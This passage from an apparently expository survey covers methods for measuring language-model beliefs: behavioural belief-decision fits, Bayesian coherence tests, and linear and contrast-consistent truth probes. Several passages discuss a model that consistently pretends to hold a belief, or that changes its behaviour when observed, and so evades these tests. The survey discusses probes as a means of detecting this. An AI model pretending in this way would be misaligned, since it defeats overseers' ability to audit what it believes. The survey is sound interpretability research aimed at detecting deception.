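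Smolin and Wilder treat the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not, where logit(z) = −α_j / β_j, as its decision threshold. For example, if the threshold is one third and β_j is 3, the model screens a patient with z = 0.2 about 11% of the time and a patient with z = 0.5 about 89% of the time. If β_j is only 1, those rates are 33% and 67%. If β_j is very high, the model in effect screens everyone above the threshold and no one below it.

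When the question asks for a probability, the equation is

a_j | z ~ Beta(z·φ, (1 − z)·φ)

The Beta distribution covers numbers between 0 and 1. Here its average is z, and the reports cluster more tightly around z as φ increases. With z = 0.3 and φ = 20, the reports average 0.3 and typically differ from it by about 0.1. This equation puts z on the probability scale. Without it, z could still rank patients by how ill the model thinks they are, but a value of 0.3 would not mean 30%.

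### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- In the social cases, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one.
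- In the scientific cases, it reads about two versions of a survey experiment and judges which one produced the higher average response.

Three of the sixteen questions ask how likely the event is: one asks for a number, one for a point on a five-point verbal scale, and one for a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One of these is a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve form four triplets that each present the same decision problem in three ways. In one triplet, the model has to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, decide whether to take a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, and decide whether to screen when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

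If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. With the stated losses, the average loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with screening, and these are equal at the same threshold of one third. The table gives the results for two patients.

| Version | Patient with p = 25% | Patient with p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
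| Threshold of 33.3% | Below it, so don't screen | Above it, so screen |
| Win 2 or lose 1 | Average loss of 0.25, so decline | Average gain of 0.20, so accept |
| Missed case costs 2, false alarm costs 1 | Screening costs 0.75 and not screening 0.50, so don't screen | Screening costs 0.60 and not screening 0.80, so screen |

The other triplets use thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on about 80% of the cases, some of which they used to decide when to stop fitting. On the remaining cases, they inferred z from the model's three likelihood judgments alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the judgments from the decisions.

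The main score for the predictions was concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For highly capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The fit was much weaker for less capable models, whose chance of acting still rose with z, but gradually and with a lot of noise. The strongest models came closer to acting whenever z passed a fixed threshold.

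### Stated probabilities and framing

A single stated probability is a good measure of z for the best models. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from that number alone and compared the resulting predictions with those based on all the other answers. For the best models, the single number gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing. For example, if the full set of answers reached a concordance of 0.90, the number alone would reach at least 0.86. The single number was a worse measure for weak models.

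A model's reported probabilities can predict its decisions perfectly and still be on the wrong scale. For example, if a model reports 20% whenever it acts as if the probability were 40%, its fitted thresholds will be too low. Smolin and Wilder checked for such problems by comparing each fitted threshold with the one in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, came closest to following the instructions. Weaker models had different thresholds for different versions of the same problem, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the question was about a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the higher thresholds for bets. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities that they apply to each decision.

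### The effect of earlier reasoning

Every question included an instruction to reason before answering. Models generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same patient may produce different arguments. To measure the effect of this randomness, Smolin and Wilder asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about a case without giving a probability. They collected five such passages for each of 30 cases in every domain, then continued from each passage five times, asking for a probability each time.

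Differences between the passages accounted for about half the variance in the answers about a single case. So if the answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, answers that continue from the same passage have a standard deviation of about 7. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked all sixteen questions after each passage. Answers to some questions predicted answers to others better when both followed the same passage than when they followed different passages about the same case, sometimes by a large margin. Predictions across different passages were still considerably better than guessing.

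Some of a model's beliefs about a patient are therefore shared across its instances, while others are specific to the instance that has just written a particular argument. An auditor who questions a fresh copy of the model may get a different answer from the one the deployed copy acted on. A model's answers may also settle over time. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model's answers were repeatedly resampled, its beliefs drifted in the early steps but stabilised after enough of them.

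### Evidence of inconsistency

Other researchers have tested whether models' beliefs obey the rules of probability and whether their actions follow from their stated beliefs, and models often do poorly. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should change a probability. If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of diabetes, and considers a new blood result three times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it, its probability should rise to about 43%. Pal and colleagues asked seven models for these quantities and compared each model's new probability with the one its other answers implied. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models also predicted the diagnosis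 less accurately after seeing the extra measurements than before.

Pal and colleagues then had the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin when the market offered mistaken odds, so an inability to work out a bet doesn't explain these stronger models' errors on the Metaculus questions.

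Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned shortcut, which often improved performance on the task. This is possible because applying Bayes' rule correctly to wrong numbers gives a wrong result. If the model in the diabetes example wrongly considered the blood result thirty times as likely in someone with diabetes, a correct calculation would raise its probability of diabetes to 88%. A model that departs from the rule may then come closer to the correct probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is faulty.

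Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested the link between reports and decisions without assuming anything about what the model values. They prove that the beliefs of any agent in a broad class of noisily rational agents must meet two conditions. First, the agent's belief must include all the information it has about the outcome that is relevant to its decision. For example, if a model's decisions help predict which patients are ill even after accounting for its stated probability, that probability leaves out information that the model used. The second condition is a general form of Smolin and Wilder's monotonicity requirement. Both conditions are needed because an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass the first.

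They gave four medical tasks to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5 that differed in how much they reasoned. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first condition, mostly by small margins. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the others. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with a weaker version of it, and one failed.

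Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If 30% of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 50% chance of heart disease and non-smokers a 20% chance, it should give a patient whose smoking status isn't specified a 29% chance. All the models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor. Those that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well here, so following the rules of probability and acting on stated beliefs seem to be separate abilities.

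### How both findings can hold

Smolin and Wilder measure whether answers are predictable, but predictable answers can still be inconsistent. A model that reports a 60% chance of an event and refuses a 2-to-1 bet on it turns down an average gain of 0.8 points, which breaks a rule of decision theory. If it does this regularly, the fit assigns it a threshold above 60% for that bet and still predicts its choices well, so an observer can use its belief to forecast what it will do.

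Perfect consistency is also too strict a requirement. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model exactly satisfied all the study's constraints on probabilities for more than 0.206% of the statement pairs tested in any domain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require coherence so that one can understand a model as viewing the world in "roughly" one way, which allows for the errors that people make all the time.

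Some violations of the rules of probability may come from noise in the reports. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that four language models made errors similar to those of people, and considered two theories of human judgment that could explain them. In one theory, people estimate probabilities by counting examples from memory, and misclassify some of them. If they misclassify 10% of examples, an event with a probability of 25% gets an average estimate of 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30%. The estimates for four such events, exactly one of which must happen, then add up to 120%, so they are open to a Dutch book even though the underlying probabilities are coherent.

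Noise could also explain part of the failure that Yamin and colleagues found. If a model's reports scatter around its real belief, its decision gives a second measurement of that belief and so helps predict the diagnosis, even when the model bases the decision on that belief alone. Yamin and colleagues also collected reports and decisions in separate conversations, and Smolin and Wilder's branching test shows that separate instances can reach different conclusions about the same patient. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using the belief inferred from all sixteen answers, and found that the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the outcome. Their test is easier to pass, however, because the sixteen answers include the decision itself.

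The models and methods differ too. Pal and colleagues used older models, and in the diabetes test they read each probability from a single letter, so the models could not reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule without reasoning. Recent reasoning models follow it exactly in problems with a known solution, and with code they can approximate it closely in harder ones. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for six small models. When these models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. With reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for three models but stayed between 15% and 50% for the smaller ones. Mentioning payoffs also changed the stated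 probabilities by well over 10 percentage points in most cases, which violates Savage's requirement that beliefs stay the same when the stakes change.

Another possible explanation for the betting results is that the prompts that asked for bets showed the market's probability, but the prompts that asked for beliefs didn't. A model that takes that probability into account could have one belief when it states its own probability and another when it bets. Pal and colleagues found that each model's bets under two different payoff rules had a correlation of about 85% to 90%, as one would expect if the bets came from a stable belief that the earlier question didn't elicit. Alternatively, the prompt may have influenced the bets, since its example was a bet on "Yes". By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about which contracts to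 accept were approximately rational given their own estimates of success.

### Belief or shared evidence

A good fit can occur even if no single belief produces all the answers. Two doctors who have never met may both pay attention to age and blood pressure, one when estimating patients' risk of kidney disease and the other when deciding whom to screen. A hidden number inferred from the first doctor's estimates would then predict the second doctor's decisions well. A language model might similarly handle different questions by separate mechanisms that respond to the same features of the patient. A useful comparison would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's probabilities. If that worked almost as well as using the model's own probabilities, the fit would mostly reflect features of the cases that both models respond to.

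In one check, Smolin and Wilder gave every case two hidden numbers instead of one. A second number should improve the predictions if something besides the probability of disease affects the decisions and varies between patients, such as a reluctance to order tests for frail people. The predictions were almost identical to those from one number, for all nine models in all three domains. Using nonlinear equations, which allow a more complicated relationship between belief and choice, didn't improve the predictions either. This is good evidence that one number is enough for these questions, but the two doctors would pass the same test if they weighed the patients' features in the same way.

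The test on unseen framings is more demanding. Here Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate equations for the parameterised decisions with a shared one:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)]

where τ_j is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as one third for the 2-to-1 bet. They fitted α and β to two of the three framings and predicted choices in the third. They also fitted the equation in two domains and predicted choices in the other, and then combined the two tests, so that both the framing and the domain were new. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked choices almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

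Sensitivity to the same evidence alone can't explain this. A habit of screening older patients doesn't determine what a model will do when a missed case becomes nine times as bad as a false alarm. The result suggests that capable models combine a probability estimate with the stakes, as Ramsey and Savage would expect of a believer. They may do so by writing an estimate in their reasoning text and comparing it with a threshold. An interpretationist could count this as a belief, whereas a representationalist would want to know whether the written estimate determines the choice.

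A model could get a perfect score on these tests while pretending to hold a belief. For example, it could believe a patient is healthy but answer all sixteen questions as if the patient were ill, and the inferred z would then describe the pretended belief. Yamin and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could also pass their tests while misreporting its beliefs. Detecting consistent pretence requires evidence from other situations or from inside the network.

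## Reading beliefs from a network's activations

If a network internally represents which claims it believes, a researcher could look for that representation in its activations and might detect pretence even when the network's answers are consistent. Since 2022, most attempts to find such a representation have used linear probes.

### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe:

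1. Collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Run each statement through the network and record the activations at one layer, at the final full stop, which is the only position that draws on the whole statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the training statements, so that the remaining numbers, h, show how each statement differs from the average.
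4. Find a list of weights, w, that makes the formula below give results near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
5. Apply the formula to statements that played no part in the fitting.

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

Here w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If the activations are the coordinates of a point, w is a direction, and the score rises as the point moves in that direction. Researchers call w a truth direction.

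Suppose a network had only two activations. After step 3, true statements average (1, 0.5) and false ones average (−1, −0.5). The simplest choice of w is the difference between these averages, (2, 1). A new statement with activations (0.8, −0.2) then scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the formula gives it an 80% probability of being true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use this difference as w. Poulis and colleagues use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights gradually to reduce the probe's errors.

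If the probe labels new statements correctly, the labels can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations. The network may never use that information. Similarly, a shop's sales records may reveal which days were rainy, because umbrella sales go up, even if nobody in the shop uses the records that way.

The probe may also have found a property that merely coincides with truth in the chosen statements. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein give the examples of being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners. Researchers can train and test probes only on settled facts, where these properties nearly always coincide with truth.

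The labels also reflect what the researcher knows rather than what the model believes. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that reads this belief correctly will count as mistaken. A probe that matches every label therefore can't be reading the model's beliefs on questions where those beliefs are false.

### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell built the best-known early probe in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the probe as a small neural network, rather than a weighted sum, that took activations from one of five layers of OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about a single subject.

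Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the probe's training statements contained no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they included some other negated sentences in the training. The probe was therefore not detecting truth, since a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values.

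A probe trained to detect truth may instead learn to detect how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements about cities and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them, but a correlation of −0.63 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that had learned to recognise likely text would therefore do well on plain statements and badly on negated ones.

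Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes only detect how likely text is. They trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on datasets where true statements tend to be more likely than false ones, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less likely. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so the activations must contain information about truth beyond how likely the text is.

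### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's beliefs without using labels. Labels limit a probe to questions that people can already answer, but people most need to know what a model believes about questions they can't answer. The researchers reasoned that truth satisfies logical rules that few other features of a network would satisfy, so they could search for a direction in the activations that fits those rules. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

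For each yes-or-no question, CCS creates two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It records the activations for both. All the "Yes" texts share features that have nothing to do with truth, so it subtracts the average of the "Yes" activations from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

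loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the probabilities toward zero. After training, the answer is "Yes" if the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels.

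Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions, to try to make the models give more wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seemed able to find correct answers in a model's activations even when the model's output was wrong.

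### Why the loss does not identify belief

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss cannot justify this conclusion. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every question, and let a probe have p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. Its confidence loss, min{h, 1 − h}², is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible total loss, and its answer to every question is h.

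For example, let h be 1 if a question has an odd number of letters and 0 if it has an even number. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so h is 0. The table compares this probe with one that gives a sensible answer.

| Probe | p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Letter-counting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

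The letter-counting probe gets a better score even though it classifies "cats are mammals" as false. Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for probes that give intermediate probabilities, using a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their values reverses the answer to a question without changing this loss, so one can change any probe's answers to any desired set and keep the same loss.

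The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can't count letters unless the activations already encode the count in a suitable way. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see what the method finds in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues started with film reviews, which the probe had to classify as positive or negative. They randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the language model Chinchilla 70B, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and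 colleagues note that the probes may only have been detecting whether the same word appeared twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer.

In another experiment, Alice's opinion was only implicit. The probe had to identify the topic of a passage. Examples in the prompt showed Alice, who disliked capitalism, answering correctly except when the topic was a company. Nearly half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new passages about companies but did well on other topics.

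Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, later fixed part of the problem. They suggest that "Banana" affects the contrast between the two texts of a pair, even though it appears in both, because networks also encode combinations of features. Whether a text contains both "positive" and "Banana", for example, does differ within a pair. They therefore sort the pairs into groups with similar activations and subtract the averages within each group. With random words in the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral 7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. They also could not reproduce the result about Alice and companies in three other models, so it may not be typical.

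Their method doesn't separate what a model believes from what it represents a character as believing, as they acknowledge. This is the harder problem, because a character's opinions are logically consistent too. If Alice thinks the review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that adding more consistency rules won't help. They also expect that representing the beliefs of many kinds of people would be useful for a model trained on internet text.

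CCS's predictions may not depend much on consistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS made similar predictions to principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most and ignores consistency. CCS's predictions seem to come mostly from the contrast between the "Yes" and "No" texts, so the method finds whatever differs most between them. This is often the truth of the answer, but it can be something else.

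### Truth directions and interventions

Marks and Tegmark used labels again and tested whether the direction they found also affected what the model did. They used three sizes of LLaMA 2 and simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two kinds of statements seem to have little in common except their truth or something close to it.

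For the interventions, they gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a third to label. While the model processed the third statement, they added the truth direction to its activations if the statement was false, or subtracted it if the statement was true. They measured the effect using the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and an edit raises the average for false statements to 0.5. The edit has covered 1.1 of the 1.4 between the two original averages, so its effect is 0.79. An effect of 1 means that the edited model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones without the edit.

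The table shows the effects on statements about Spanish words. The first three directions came from statements about cities and their negations, and the last from likely and unlikely text.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
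| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of averages, likely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three methods in the upper rows classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the smaller model. Accuracy therefore didn't reliably indicate whether the network used a direction. The interventions can mislead too. In the last row, a direction for likely text often changed the labels, perhaps because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. The edits show that the model relies on something close to truth when asked to label statements. Marks and Tegmark note that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

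They also found that directions for plain and negated statements could be nearly at right angles. Bürger and colleagues explained this in 2024 with two directions. True statements lie on the same side along the general direction, whether or not they contain "not". The second direction depends on polarity, so true plain statements lie on one side along it and true negated statements lie on the other.

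A probe can classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. For example, one activation might be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while another is +2 for true plain statements and false negated ones, and −2 for the rest. A probe that adds the two gives true plain statements 3 and false ones −3. But it gives true negated statements −1 and false ones +1, so it gets both wrong. If the second activation were half as large as the first, the probe would classify all four kinds correctly.

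### How stable the directions are

These results are from 2022 to 2024, and newer work has found that truth directions depend on more than negation. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction became dominant. The pair of directions therefore seems to be a stage in the network's computation rather than its settled way of representing truth.

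A probe fitted to an early layer can be accurate on statements like those it was trained on and still fail on negated ones. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward, but up to layer 10 they ranked almost every false negated statement above every true one. This error disappeared in the middle layers.

Probes can also transfer poorly to claims that are harder than the ones they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on the same kind of claim about five cities. Given one true and one false claim, the probe scored the true one higher only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 82%, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. Probes trained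 on sums with two operations did little better than guessing on sums with three.

Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at a right angle to the original in some layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Asking the model to judge a statement therefore seems to change how the network processes it, which is a problem for monitoring beliefs while a model is doing another task.

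Poulis and colleagues also summarise related findings. Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies it as true. This could be evidence that the probe detects belief, because beliefs should respond to new evidence. Haller and colleagues found in the same year that probes are fragile when the wording of statements is altered, which is harder to defend. Ying and colleagues proposed in 2026 that networks have truth directions that vary in generality, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

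The four models that Poulis and colleagues tested have 2 to 9 billion weights. Marks and Tegmark had found that larger models represent truth more uniformly. For instance, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model. The largest models of 2026 may therefore have more stable directions than Poulis and colleagues' results suggest.

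### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know. Researchers test this on settled facts. The reason for the requirement is that true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks.
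- **Coherence.** Readings for logically related statements should fit together, and rewording a claim should not change its reading. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't.
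- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work for cities, numbers and medicine. Researchers test this by training a probe on one subject and applying it to another.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state to decide what to output. Researchers test this by editing the state.

Uniformity is partly for the researcher's benefit. A network might track truth perfectly but reverse the direction that represents it from one subject to the next, so a probe trained on one subject would be useless for the others. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better tools could make a more complicated scheme count as uniform, for example if researchers could predict which layer to read for each kind of sentence.

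Use is the hardest requirement to test, because the effect of a belief on behaviour also depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for effects on practical tasks. For example, if a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher changes its activations to shift the reading for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something else. This test is broader than asking the model to label statements, and closer to what a belief does in a person.

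The table scores the main methods on the evidence above.

| Method | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | Good on plain statements | Fails on negation | Partial: designed to work on new topics | Not tested |
| CCS | Moderate, and poor when the prompt contains distractions | Weak: trained on opposite answers, but fragile when sentences contain "not" | Partial: transfers between tasks but depends on the prompt | Mixed: edits work better in the larger model |
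| Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages | Good on simple facts in larger models | Better when training includes opposites | Partial: transfers between topics, but directions can differ | Strong, but only for labelling statements |
| Poulis and colleagues' probes | Very good on simple facts, poor on harder sums | Good on negation from the middle layers on | Weak across difficulty and instructions | Not tested |

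No method does well on all four. The strongest evidence of use comes from short statements about settled facts, where people have the least need to know what a model believes.

### The possibility of being wrong

Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a probe has found a representation of some property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information condition with their accuracy condition, and Harding's use condition with their own use condition. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in Harding's account, because a noun being plural doesn't have the kind of logical consequences that a claim being true does.

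The misrepresentation condition separates a representation from a mere correlate. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not an error. A map that shows a bridge where there is none is wrong, because its users rely on it to show where the bridges are. A belief must meet this condition, since anything that can be true must also be capable of being false.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant in their case. A state that marks claims as true can misrepresent a claim by marking it as true when it is false, and editing experiments already show what happens when the mark is wrong. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats the condition as a check on whether a theory of representation is adequate, not as a way to work out what a state represents.

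They are right that the condition adds little in principle, but it suggests a test that the experiments on truth directions mostly lack. The errors in those experiments come from the researcher's edits, and a better test would use the model's own mistakes. If a model consistently outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia and plans a diplomatic visit accordingly, a probe that reads its belief should mark the claim as true. If the probe marks it as false, either the model represents the correct answer but outputs the wrong one, or the probe is tracking something other than the belief that guides the plan. Kevin Liu and colleagues documented such disagreements between probes and outputs in 2023, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

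### Thought logging

Chalmers argues that researchers should go well beyond truth probes and identify a network's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals. He calls this approach propositional interpretability. In his view, knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough to understand it, because the concepts of killing and humans are active both in a system that represents the instruction to kill humans and in one that represents the instruction not to. Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal.

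Chalmers's long-term challenge is to build a thought logger, which would take the computational facts about an AI system, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. An extended version would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. A complete log is impossible, since anyone who believes one claim arguably also believes endless others of the form "that claim or some other one". Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, or the most important attitudes.

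He finds that each existing method supplies part of this. Truth probes read whole propositions, but each usually needs its own training examples with known answers, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress by training separate probes for names, for countries, and for which name goes with which country. Together, these probes could read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of features without anyone specifying them in advance, but most of them are more like concepts than propositions. Reasoning text is already in sentences, but it can omit or misstate what influenced the answer.

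Chalmers's proposal doesn't require AI systems to have minds, only "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has in a simple form. This avoids a long dispute about AI minds, but makes it less clear what counts as a correct log. A log that predicts a system's behaviour could be correct in the interpretationist's sense without corresponding to anything in particular inside the network.

### The objection from fragility

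In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are too fragile to identify attitudes without much more attention to behaviour. They worry that probes find the concepts researchers look for. In the research on Othello, the results depended heavily on whether the probe looked for black and white squares or for squares belonging to the current player and the opponent. Similarly, a probe for truth might give good results when the network is really tracking what most experts believe.

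Friedman and Duede's main objection uses Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. A person accepts a claim when they treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not they believe it. A builder who thinks a cable is probably dead may still accept that it is live while she works near it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes. An accepted claim can influence outputs, fit with other claims and appear in many subjects, so a state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements might be a belief or an acceptance. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, and that researchers should vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

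Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues as an example of the approach they favour. The researchers asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their answers and their choices had often changed. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report and act on this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

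But the same distinction is a problem for the behavioural study. A model that chooses reusable cutlery after a debate may have changed its mind, or it may be going along with the conversation. The two observed changes are consistent with either explanation, and which one is correct affects what the model will do in its next conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein could add that internal access allows some tests that behaviour alone does not, such as changing one internal state without changing the prompt.

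They also argued for looking inside language models because the models had so little behaviour to observe. In 2024 they described the models as having no long-term plans and no robust ways of changing the world. That argument is weaker now that agents carry out long tasks with many tools. The argument that a model may be pretending is no weaker, because observing more behaviour doesn't help much if all of it is part of the same pretence. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models' reports can mislead and that a model may change its behaviour when it detects that someone is observing it.

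Friedman and Duede can reply that the best internal evidence already depends on behaviour. Marks and Tegmark's edits count as evidence of use only because they changed the model's labels. Only behaviour can meet the requirement of use, and Chalmers also gives behaviour and environment a place in his project. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods outright, but they deny that these methods can provide even most of the account.

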